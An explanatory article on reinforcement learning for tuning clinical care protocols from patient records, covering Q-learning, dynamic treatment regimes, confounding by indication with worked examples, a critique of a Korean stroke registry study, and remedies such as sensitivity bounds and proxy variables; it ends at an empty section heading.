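# Reinforcement learning for care protocols tuned on long-term patient outcomes: how refinement goes wrong

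## What does it mean to tune a care protocol on patient outcomes?

A care protocol is a rule that maps what a clinic knows about a patient to a treatment or a recommendation. Examples include a table for adjusting insulin, a threshold for adding a second blood-pressure drug, and a schedule of reminders to take a walk. Experts usually write these rules from trial results and experience. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm instead takes many treatment histories, scores each by how the patient fared, and finds the rule expected to score highest in future patients. The technical literature calls this rule a policy. Refinement means replacing a protocol, once or repeatedly, with a new version learned from patient outcomes.

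This differs from supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns to reproduce the labels on its training examples. Training an algorithm to copy doctors' prescriptions assumes that those prescriptions were correct. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers that assumption doubtful for insulin, because metabolism is complex and patients respond differently to the same drug. Reinforcement learning instead treats a past prescription as something a doctor tried, and judges it by the patient's outcome.

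### States, actions and rewards

A clinic might review the insulin dose of a patient with type 2 diabetes every month. The state is the patient's record at each review, which includes the latest HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months), weight, kidney function, other drugs, and any episodes of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose). The action is to raise the dose, lower it or leave it alone. The reward is a number that scores what happens afterwards, and the algorithm's task is to make the total reward large. A protocol chooses the action from the state. It can be a single rule, such as "Raise the dose by two units if HbA1c is above 7% and there has been no hypoglycaemia since the last review", or a neural network that takes in the whole record and outputs a dose.

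*Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Bee and colleagues, 2021) provides a real version of the example, using a registry of 189,520 outpatients in Singapore. For glucose treatment, the researchers represented the patient's state as 49 numbers and allowed 13 actions: no change, a higher dose, a lower dose, the addition of one of seven classes of drug, or a move to one of three insulin regimens. The reward was +1 if HbA1c was below 7% three to six months later and −1 otherwise, with a further −2 for an episode of hypoglycaemia. At the patient's last visit, the formula added 4 if the patient had avoided complications and death, and subtracted 4 otherwise. An episode of hypoglycaemia therefore reduced the reward by the same amount as a slip from controlled to uncontrolled HbA1c. The researchers chose these weights based on how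 important they considered each outcome, and different judgments could have produced a different protocol from the same patients.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the algorithm needs an exchange rate between them. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The value of a protocol is the total discounted reward that patients can expect under it:

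V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Sun and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.9, and the discount applies at every step. If the steps are monthly reviews, a reward one year away counts for 0.9¹², or about 28% of its full weight, and a reward five years away for less than 0.2%, so kidney failure five years away would hardly affect the dose. With γ at 0.99, the same five-year reward keeps about 55% of its weight. But Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, that a high factor can amplify noise and yield a protocol that works poorly in new patients.

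### The Q-learning update

To choose between actions, an algorithm needs a value for each of them. The usual notation is Q(s, a): the total discounted reward to expect if a patient in state s receives action a now and the best possible protocol from then on. Nobody knows these numbers at the outset. Q-learning, a method that Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, trace to Watkins and Dayan, starts from guesses and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

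Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in that state. The update adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action, then moves the old estimate towards that sum by a fraction α of the difference, where α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1.

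Suppose the current estimate for "raise the dose" in our patient's state is 3.0. The clinic raises the dose, the next HbA1c is on target, and the reward is +1. The best action in the new state has an estimated value of 4.0. With γ at 0.9, this step gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6, which is 1.6 above the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1 × 1.6, to 3.16. The algorithm repeats this update many times over every step of every record, and the finished protocol recommends the action with the highest Q in the patient's state.

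The method is attractive for old records because it can work even if the doctors who produced them did not follow a good protocol. Its formula uses the best next action, not the one the doctor actually took. Q-learning in its simple form, which stores one number for each pair of state and action, is guaranteed to converge on the right answer if every such pair occurs infinitely often, as Riachi and colleagues note, but no archive comes close to meeting that condition.

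In small problems the Q values fit in a table. *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* describes a protocol for high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes, learned from the records of 14,934 Korean patients. It has 108 possible states and 14 possible drug combinations, so the table has 1,512 entries. Sun and colleagues used 49 measurements, many of them continuous, which would not fit in such a table, so they trained a neural network to estimate Q instead. The network generalises from similar patients, but it also estimates Q for actions that no clinician ever tried in similar patients, and those estimates tend to be too high.

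### A case with two steps

Looking ahead can change the choice of drug even with only two reviews. Suppose the clinic can start our patient on drug A or drug B, and scores each period between 0 and 1. Drug A yields 0.6 now and 0.5 later, while drug B yields 0.5 now and 0.8 later. A clinic that judges by the next result chooses A, but an algorithm that adds up both periods starts with B, because B totals 1.3 and A totals 1.1. Discounting the later score narrows B's lead, but B stays ahead as long as γ is above one third.

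The "later" figures depend on a second decision. Suppose that after drug B the clinic can either add a small dose of insulin, which yields 0.8, or carry on unchanged, which yields 0.4. The algorithm settles this second decision first and credits drug B with the better result. If the clinic never adds the insulin in practice, drug B yields only 0.9 in total and drug A is the better choice. The value of a first treatment therefore depends on what follows it. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, make a similar point about disease remission: a drug with no immediate benefit may work better in combination with a second drug than a drug that succeeds at once on its own.

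### Dynamic treatment regimes

Statisticians came to the same problem separately and call a protocol a dynamic treatment regime. Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, defined a regime as a list of decision rules, one per time interval, for tailoring treatment to a patient's changing status, and set out to use experimental or observational data to estimate the list with the best average result. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, credit Murphy and James Robins as the pioneers. *Demystifying Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* shows that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins', although the methods are not fully equivalent. The backward calculation for drugs A and B is the standard way to find the best regime.

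Statisticians added an account of when records are enough to answer the question. They begin from potential outcomes, the results a patient would have had under each possible sequence of treatments. The record shows only one of these. Wang and Tom list four conditions that connect the recorded outcome to the unrecorded ones. The recorded outcome must be the one that belongs to the treatment the patient received. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Every treatment under consideration must have had some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient, a condition known as positivity or coverage. And among patients with the same record, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared under the alternatives.

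For the diabetes clinic, coverage means that among patients with an HbA1c of 9% and failing kidneys, doctors sometimes raised the insulin and sometimes did not. An analyst can look for this in the archive. The last condition fails if a doctor kept the dose low because a patient seemed frail and nobody recorded the frailty, and an analyst cannot detect that failure from the archive. Murphy, Van Der Lann and Robins (2001) described this difficulty in *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes*, observing that the people who receive the most treatment are generally the most severely ill.

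Statisticians also have a matching trial design, the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART). It randomises treatment at every decision point, not only at entry, so the last condition holds by design. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* calls it the gold standard for evaluating regimes.

The two traditions also differ in the kind of rule they produce. Wang and Tom use a simulated data set of 500 patients with two decisions each. Their resulting rule is to treat at the first visit if a certain measurement is below 204, and at the second if it is below 312. A doctor can read that rule and object to it. However, simple regression models may fit badly, and a badly fitting model can yield the wrong rule. Even if a linear model fits the last stage perfectly, the stage before it depends on the maximum over later choices,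 which makes the relationship nonlinear. Reinforcement learning brings flexible models that can fit such relationships, along with methods for long sequences of decisions and for learning while care goes on. Wang and Tom grant that these models are powerful, but they use simpler ones because flexible models usually lead to complicated rules that are hard to interpret.

### Learning from records and learning during care

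Most reinforcement learning outside medicine is online, meaning the algorithm acts, observes the result and tries something else. In a computer game, a bad experiment harms no one. In medicine, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) explain in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, deliberately exploring possibly harmful treatments would expose patients to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. Medical researchers therefore mostly rely on offline reinforcement learning, which learns entirely from existing records. Those records reflect the clinicians' policy, the pattern of decisions that doctors followed at the time, and the algorithm cannot test what would have happened if they had decided differently.

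A simulator can partly avoid this problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues first trained a model of how glucose responds to insulin, using data from 12,981 hospital patients and 119,941 days of treatment, and then used that model to train a dosing protocol. They could test doses freely this way, but only on simulated patients, so the simulator's errors about real patients can carry over into the protocol's doses.

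Online learning is used during care in some settings where a single action can do little harm. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the PEARL trial, in which an algorithm chose messages to encourage Fitbit app users to walk. For each message, the algorithm randomly either used the option it predicted would earn the highest reward or picked at random from all the options, so that it kept learning about the others. Each week the researchers retrained the model on all the data so far and tested it on held-out data before using it.

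PEARL is also an example of repeated refinement, with a new version every week. Repeated refinement does not require experiments on patients. Our diabetes clinic could learn a protocol from its archive, use it unchanged for a year, and then learn a second version from that year's records. Unlike the original archive, which records doctors' own choices, those records would reflect treatment decisions guided at least in part by the first protocol.

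### Intensive care, chronic disease and health apps

In intensive care, decisions follow one another within hours and the main outcome is known within days or weeks. Typical actions are the dose of intravenous fluid and the dose or timing of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician, a protocol for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), used a simple reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. This reward is hard to dispute, but Riachi and colleagues point out that it requires more data, because the algorithm has to work out which of many decisions led to the outcome. Some researchers therefore add small rewards during treatment. Murray and colleagues discuss OVISS, a study of more than 14,000 patients that sought the best moment to start vasopressin in septic shock. Its reward subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 for a reduction in the dose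 of norepinephrine, another vasopressor. Ignoring discounting, twenty reductions are enough to offset a death, and Murray and colleagues caution that small rewards can accumulate in this way.

In chronic disease, the same problem extends over years. The actions are changes of drug or dose at outpatient visits, and the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as heart attacks, kidney failure or loss of sight, may come long after the decisions that contributed to them. The Singapore reward combines a laboratory value, which is available within months and serves as a surrogate for later harm, with complications and death over up to six years. The Korean blood-pressure protocol based its reward on quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the person's health during that year.

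Health apps work on the scale of a day. PEARL had 12 actions, which combined six message themes with two delivery times. The reward was the relative change in steps over the following 24 hours, so a user who normally walks 5,000 steps and walks 5,500 after a message contributes +0.1. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* reports on a similar trial, DIAMANTE, which sent daily text messages to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression and also measured steps. PEARL's algorithm was a contextual bandit, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that picks each action for its immediate reward and ignores its effect on later days. This amounts to a discount factor of zero, so a bandit choosing between drugs A and B would choose A. That may be a reasonable simplification for a message about walking, but a message that increases steps today and irritates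 the user for a week still counts as a success on the day it is sent.

### Why the approach attracts clinicians

Guidelines rest largely on average effects, which can mislead. Wang and Tom note that a treatment with a negligible average effect may still benefit some patients, and that its effect on one person can change as the disease changes. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, an insulin regimen may suit some patients better than others, or suit a patient only for a time, and standard guidance combined with a physician's experience cannot fully account for this.

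The other attraction is that sequences of decisions are nearly impossible to test in conventional trials, which randomise patients once and compare what follows. The Singapore study had 13 possible actions, so monthly reviews would allow 13¹², or about 23 trillion, different sequences in a single year. Even the I-SPY2 trial in breast cancer, which does randomise patients again, has only two decision points. Hospital records already contain millions of decisions and their consequences, and Sun and colleagues present retrospective study as a reasonable alternative where trials are too costly or impractical. Interest has grown as a result. Frommeyer and colleagues found 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 that met their criteria, mainly in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health, with a sharp rise after 2020.

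Whether records can support a new protocol depends on every step between the patient and that protocol. First, the doctor records the patient's care. If our patient has been eating badly and the doctor cuts the insulin for that reason without noting it, the record shows a lower dose followed by a poor month, so the lower dose appears to be the cause. Next, somebody turns the record into a reward, which may give +1 for an HbA1c below 7% even if the patient's kidneys are getting worse. The algorithm then builds a protocol by picking the actions with the highest estimates, which favours actions that happened to do well in a handful of patients. Finally, the clinic applies the protocol to new patients and uses their records to develop the next version. The Q-learning update has no term for any of these errors. It takes the state and the reward as given, so more records of the same kind make its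 estimates less variable but no more accurate.

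## Why can patient records make the wrong treatment look right?

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who tend to do worse whatever treatment they get. A treatment can therefore be associated with bad outcomes in the records even if it helps everyone who receives it. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome. An analyst can correct for the reasons that doctors write down, but *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) points out that doctors also act on early warning signs and clinical intuition that the records don't include.

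### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has seen 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases of an illness. Treatment cuts deaths from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Its doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
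| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

Treated patients do better in both of the first two rows but worse in the total row, because most treated patients had severe illness and most untreated patients had mild illness.

If the state includes severity, the algorithm compares patients within each row and recommends treating everyone, which lowers mortality to 22.5%. If the state leaves severity out, the algorithm has only the bottom row to use, so it recommends withholding treatment and estimates mortality at 18%. But half of the hospital's future patients will be severe cases, and without treatment 30% of all patients will die, compared with 25.5% under the doctors. For every 2,000 patients, the hospital would have 90 more deaths than under the doctors, instead of the 150 fewer it expected.

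da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formulas. Let u be a factor that influences both the action a and the reward R but is missing from the state s. The average reward in the records is

E[R | s, a] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

and the average reward if someone sets the action regardless of u is

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

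with both sums taken over all values of u. The only difference is the last term. Among treated patients 80% are severe, so the first formula gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. Among all patients 50% are severe, so the second gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. Q-learning averages over recorded rewards, so it converges on the first number, while a hospital that adopts the protocol gets the second.

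The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. Women who took hormone replacement therapy tended to be healthier to begin with, and *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) cites the therapy as a clear case of a policy learned from observational data that did harm because of confounding. End-of-life decisions cause a different problem, because doctors withdraw treatment from patients who move to comfort care. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) warns that if the records omit this context, an algorithm may withdraw treatment from other patients too.

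### When treatment changes severity

In long-term care, a patient's severity today depends partly on yesterday's treatment and also influences tomorrow's treatment. Suppose the hospital's 2,000 patients were all alike on day 1, and doctors gave a first dose of a drug to half of them, chosen at random. On day 2, 25% of the patients who had the dose are severe, compared with 75% of the others. That makes 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients, and the table above shows what happens to them next. Deaths depend only on severity and treatment on day 2.

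An analyst who ignores severity will again conclude that treatment on day 2 is harmful. The usual correction, comparing only patients of equal severity, gives the right answer for day 2 but makes the first dose look useless. Among severe patients who get the same treatment on day 2, those who had the first dose die as often as those who did not, because the dose worked by keeping patients out of the severe group. Statisticians call this time-varying confounding.

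The backward calculation from the example of drugs A and B solves this problem. The analyst starts with day 2, compares the options separately for severe and mild cases, and finds that treatment is best for both. With treatment, 40% of severe patients and 5% of mild ones die. The analyst then applies these rates to the mix of severe and mild cases that each choice on day 1 produces. With the first dose, mortality is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 14%. Without it, mortality is about 31%. Epidemiologists call this method g-computation, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that it matches the backward induction of reinforcement learning under the conditions in the next section.

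Reinforcement learning can handle time-varying severity correctly if severity is part of the state. If severity is missing from the state on day 2, the algorithm recommends the first dose, withholds the second treatment and estimates mortality at 13%, when it would actually be 20%.

### Sequential exchangeability and coverage

Two of the conditions that Wang and Tom listed matter most here. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, write the first as follows, for every decision t and every sequence of actions ā:

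R_t(ā), …, R_T(ā), S_{t+1}(ā), …, S_T(ā) ⟂ A_t | H_t

H_t is everything on record up to decision t, A_t is the action the doctor took, R(ā) and S(ā) are the potential rewards and states under the sequence ā, and ⟂ means "is independent of". This condition on the doctor's choice, called sequential exchangeability or sequential ignorability, must hold at every decision. The second condition, coverage, sets a minimum probability η for every action:

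P(A_t = a | H_t) ≥ η > 0

Coverage holds in the worked case because doctors treated between 20% and 80% of each group. Exchangeability holds only if the history includes severity. In practice, each extra variable makes exchangeability more plausible but coverage harder to achieve, because it leaves fewer similar patients to compare. Long sequences also make coverage harder. If η is 0.2, a particular sequence of ten actions may have a probability as low as 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) reports that estimation became difficult beyond ten steps in simulations for this reason.

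A larger archive does not restore exchangeability. With 2,000 patients, the apparent 15-point harm of treatment has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. With two million patients, the margin shrinks to about 0.1 points, but the estimate is still 15 points of harm when the truth is 7.5 points of benefit. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) explain in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* that several "worlds" can produce identical records. The bottom row of the table fits the world of the example and a world in which severity plays no role and treatment kills equally well, and more records of the same kind cannot distinguish them. More records do improve coverage of rare actions, but they add nothing about an action that doctors never take in a given kind of patient.

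Conservative algorithms don't solve this problem either. Conservative Q-learning, a common method for offline data, lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records, which keeps the protocol close to what doctors did. In the worked case, doctors treated exactly half of all patients. Without severity in the state, both actions look equally common and receive the same penalty, so the algorithm still withholds treatment. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) likewise treats hidden confounding as a separate problem from poor coverage, which conservative Q-learning was designed to address. Even when poor coverage is the problem, the penalty only keeps the protocol away from untried actions and cannot show whether one of them would have been better.

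Pace and colleagues propose a different penalty. They train several models that all fit the records but are based on different assumptions about the hidden factor, and they reduce the value of each action in proportion to how much the models' estimates for it differ. This improved results on a simulated sepsis benchmark and on health records. But the method samples only some of the models that could fit the records, so the protection depends on whether the sample includes one close to reality. The researchers also have to choose the size of the penalty.

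### The Korean stroke study

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026), who works for the medical AI company JLK, looked for confounding in a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The algorithms chose among six combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The main outcome was the three-month score on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

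The study covered five families of algorithms and 14 rewards but did not test every combination. Rhee first ran all five families with the same reward, and none showed a gain over the doctors. The later experiments varied the reward but used only one version of conservative Q-learning. Rhee estimated each gain with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second model to predict how a protocol would perform.

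The standard reward was the negative of the Rankin score divided by six, with a penalty for death and a bonus for a near-complete recovery. A second version added a penalty for early neurological deterioration, meaning a marked worsening within 72 hours. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 variables described as baseline, and based the reward on the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Under this reward, a score of 3 is good for a patient predicted to score 4 and bad for one predicted to score 1. Rhee treated early deterioration the same way.

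| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 | 0.048 |
| Standard, prognosis removed | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 | 0.132 |
| With deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from final score only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 | not given |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from both parts | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 | 0.291 |
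| One-year score | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 | 0.001 |
| One-year score, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 | 0.843 |

The apparent gain of 0.0101 thus fell to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The one-year analysis of 35,744 patients showed the same pattern, but it used the same registry, so it is not an independent replication. All of these gains are tiny. One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 on the reward scale, so 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point, and Rhee takes one full point as the smallest difference that matters clinically.

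Rhee attributes the problem to "reward-embedded confounding", in which the Rankin score mostly reflects how ill patients were on arrival, so differences in initial illness can appear to be a benefit of the protocol. Two analyses without reinforcement learning support a cautious reading. In the first, Rhee modelled outcomes separately for patients with and without statins, and the apparent benefit fell by 75% once prognosis was removed. The second, a direct analysis of recurrent ischaemic stroke, found no significant reduction from any of the treatments. It also found a clear case of confounding by indication. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, those on anticoagulants had more recurrences of any kind, but their initial strokes had also been more severe, and only 527 patients were available for comparison.

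### Does the shrinkage measure confounding?

Removing prognosis should not have changed the gain at all if the evaluation had been exact. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015), in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, proved a result for single decisions which implies that subtracting any function g of baseline variables X from the outcome R shifts the value V of every rule d by the same amount:

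V(d; R − g) = V(d; R) − E[g(X)]

The same holds over two decisions, because baseline variables are fixed before the first one. The difference between two protocols therefore stays the same.

In the worked case, 42% of severe patients and 9% of mild ones die under the doctors' mix of treatments, an average of 25.5%. Subtracting these predictions changes the estimate for treating everyone from 22.5% to −3%, and the estimate for treating no one from 30% to 4.5%, so the difference between them stays at 7.5 points. But if an analyst compares treated with untreated patients and ignores severity, the subtraction turns an apparent harm of 15 points into an apparent benefit of 4.8, because treated patients do 2.4 points better than predicted and untreated patients 2.4 points worse. If subtracting baseline prognosis changes the estimated difference between treatments, the evaluation had not fully adjusted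 for prognosis.

Zhou and colleagues' lemma is an algebraic identity that holds for any joint distribution of baseline variables, treatments and outcomes, so it holds whatever the reward contains. Rhee argues that guarantees of this kind fail when the reward carries a confounding pathway, but what Rhee calls "reward-embedded confounding" looks more like ordinary confounding by indication that the evaluation failed to remove. Rhee also finds it notable that the bias made the learned protocol look good, since confounding by indication usually makes treatment look harmful. Both happen in the worked case, because a protocol that withholds treatment looks good when treatment looks harmful.

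The adjustment may have failed because the evaluation model fitted the effect of severity poorly. It may also have failed because that model used 421 variables, while the prognosis model used 743, and some of the missing variables may have influenced the doctors' choices. In that case the shrinkage does reflect confounding, by factors that were recorded but that the algorithm could not use.

Other explanations don't involve confounding. Rhee trained a new protocol for each reward, so the table compares different protocols as well as different rewards. Zhou and colleagues note that the choice of g matters in small samples, although in theory it makes no difference. *Multi-Label Residual Weighted Learning for Individualized Combination Treatment Rule* (2023) finds that shifting the outcome can change the learned rule when an algorithm minimises an approximation of the true error. The three-month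 reward without prognosis also dropped the penalty for death and the bonus for recovery, so the baseline prediction is not its only difference from the standard reward. The one-year comparison is cleaner because its two final rewards subtract different baseline quantities from the same score.

The estimates are also noisy. The step from −0.0065 to +0.0025 only subtracts the predicted risk of early deterioration, so in theory it should have changed nothing. It moved the estimate by 0.0090 (p = 0.279), almost as much as the whole apparent gain of 0.0101. Rhee reports that removing prognosis from the final score accounts for 218.6% of the net change. The figure exceeds 100% because removing prognosis takes the estimate below zero and the next step raises it again, so it is hard to interpret as the share of the gain due to confounding.

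### How much real benefit did the method remove?

A model that predicts outcomes from baseline variables also learns part of the treatment's effect, because those variables predict who gets treated. In the worked case, the true benefit was 7.5 points, but the unadjusted comparison gave 4.8 after the subtraction, so the method removed 36% of the benefit. For statins, Rhee estimated this loss at 27% using a formula and at 24–26% by adding known effects to synthetic data. Correcting for a 27% loss raises the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still very small.

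This correction is limited because it comes from a comparison of statins with no statins, while the protocol chose among six combinations at two points in time. Also, about 90% of the patients took a statin, and only 22% had a probability of treatment between 0.1 and 0.9, so the data contain little direct evidence about what statins did for the other 78%.

A more serious doubt concerns the 743 variables. Rhee's appendix lists discharge scores and length of stay among the variables removed from the algorithm's state, but the only variables it mentions removing from the prognosis model are treatment indicators. If the discharge scores stayed in that model, it used more than baseline information. A drug that helped a patient recover before discharge would then have improved both the discharge score and the prediction, and subtracting the prediction would have removed that benefit. The synthetic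 test could not have detected this, because Rhee added the artificial effects to the final score without changing the discharge scores.

The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the gain of 0.0101, but much weaker grounds for estimating how much of it came from confounding or for concluding that the protocol had no true advantage.

### The E-value of 18

Rhee's most striking contrast is that the gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37 and still disappeared. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017 as a measure of how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1 it is

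E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the worked case, treated patients die 1.83 times as often as untreated ones, which gives an E-value of 3.07. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole excess if it were about three times as common among treated patients and tripled the risk of death. Severe illness is more than strong enough, since it is four times as common among treated patients and raises the risk of death at least fivefold.

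Rhee converted a difference in reward to a risk ratio with the formula RR = exp(gain ÷ standard error). The resulting E-value depends on the precision of the estimate as well as its size, so the same gain yields a higher E-value when the standard error is smaller. In Rhee's own alternative calculations, the E-value for the same gain is 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the repeated evaluations count as independent.

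VanderWeele and Ding suggested a different approximation for continuous outcomes, based on the effect size in standard deviations, RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d). The gain of 0.06 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.7 points gives d = 0.036 and an E-value of about 1.2, so a very weak confounder could account for it. Rhee acknowledges that the earlier conversion is non-standard and probably too high, and argues that this only strengthens the case against the gain. But it also removes the contrast, because with a conventional E-value the result would have looked fragile from the start. Rhee is right that an E-value concerns unrecorded confounders and cannot reveal a failure to adjust for recorded ones.

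### Remedies and their assumptions

In **target trial emulation**, the analyst writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitates that trial with the records. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) lists what to specify: who is eligible, the treatment strategies, how patients are assigned to them, the follow-up period, the outcome, the comparison and the analysis plan. This prevents some mistakes, such as counting the time a patient had to survive before treatment as time under treatment. *Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes Using Irregularly Observed Data* (2025) extends the idea to patients who visit at irregular intervals, by imitating a trial that randomises both treatments and visit times. Emulation still needs exchangeability, so if nobody recorded severity, emulating even a perfectly specified trial would produce the same 15 points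 of harm.

**Sensitivity bounds** replace the assumption of no hidden confounding with a limit on its strength. Suppose an analyst of the worked case has no data on severity, but assumes that an unrecorded factor can raise or lower a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor Γ compared with the average. At Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding and treatment looks harmful. At Γ = 1.83, the records are also consistent with a treatment that has no effect: half the patients could have a 65% chance of treatment and a 51% chance of death whether or not they are treated, while the other half have a 35% chance of treatment and never die. The doctors' decisions in the example correspond to Γ = 4. With that limit, mortality could be anywhere from 21% to 58% if everyone is treated and from 11% to 45% if no one is. The true values of 22.5% and 30% lie within these ranges, but the ranges overlap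 too much to show which protocol is better.

Kallus and Zhou use limits of this kind to look for protocols that improve on current practice under every form of confounding the limits allow. They tested their method with partly artificial outcomes on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial of hormone therapy alongside an observational study. Their method improved on the baseline, while protocols learned by methods that ignored confounding did harm. Namkoong and colleagues extended bounds to sequences of decisions and obtained useful ranges in simulations of sepsis and autism care, assuming that hidden confounding mainly affects a single decision. That assumption would be hard to defend in a diabetes clinic, where a doctor may notice unrecorded frailty at every review. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate if the range is narrow and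 collecting more data if it is wide. But a narrow range is reassuring only if the limit is realistic, and the limit cannot be worked out from the records.

**Proxy variables** are measurements affected by the hidden factor. Suppose a blood test is positive in 70% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones, and in 62% of treated patients. If the result depends only on severity, the share of severe cases among treated patients must be (0.62 − 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30), or 80%. In practice nobody knows the test's positive rates for severe and mild patients, so the methods combine several proxies to avoid needing those rates. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use this approach to correct the reward in a model learned from confounded records. Their proxies must satisfy an invertibility condition, which roughly means that different hidden states must produce different patterns of proxy results. A test that is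 positive in 52% of severe and 48% of mild patients would barely meet this condition, and dividing by 0.04 would magnify any sampling error 25 times.

An instrument is something that changes the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Rhee tried using each hospital's rate of anticoagulant prescription, since similar patients may get different drugs at different hospitals. The rate predicted treatment strongly, but Rhee rejected it as an instrument because 10 of 28 checks showed significant differences in patients or care between hospitals with high and low rates. Liao and colleagues combine instruments, proxies and negative controls (variables that the treatment cannot affect, or that cannot affect the outcome) from several data sets, then add a conservative penalty for poor coverage. Their approach requires knowing which causal mechanisms are the same in every data set, and they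 have so far tested it only in numerical experiments.

**Confounders that are missing only when the protocol is used.** Sometimes the archive contains a variable that the protocol may not use, such as a patient's income, or cannot obtain in time. Kim and colleagues call this runtime confounding. A common response is to delete the variable before training, which recreates the original problem. They instead keep it for learning and weight each recorded decision by

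(probability of the action under the new protocol, given the variables available in use) ÷ (probability of the action under the doctors, given everything on record)

In the worked case, suppose the archive records severity but the protocol won't have access to it. For a protocol that treats no one, each untreated severe patient gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and each untreated mild patient gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The 180 recorded deaths among untreated patients then count as 100 × 5 + 80 × 1.25 = 600 out of 2,000, which gives the correct death rate of 30%. If the weights ignore severity, every untreated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimate returns to 18%.

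The best protocol here treats everyone, so it doesn't need severity as an input, even though the algorithm needed it to find that protocol. If treatment instead raised deaths among mild patients from 10% to 12%, a protocol that used severity would treat only severe cases and reach 25% mortality, while the best protocol without it would still treat everyone and reach 26%. Kim and colleagues provide a statistical test for this kind of loss, so a clinic can judge whether the variable is worth collecting. Their evidence comes from simulations, and the method assumes that the archive contains every confounder. It would help a clinic whose doctors recorded frailty in notes that the protocol cannot read, but not if they never recorded it.

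## How does cutting a record into time steps distort what is learned?

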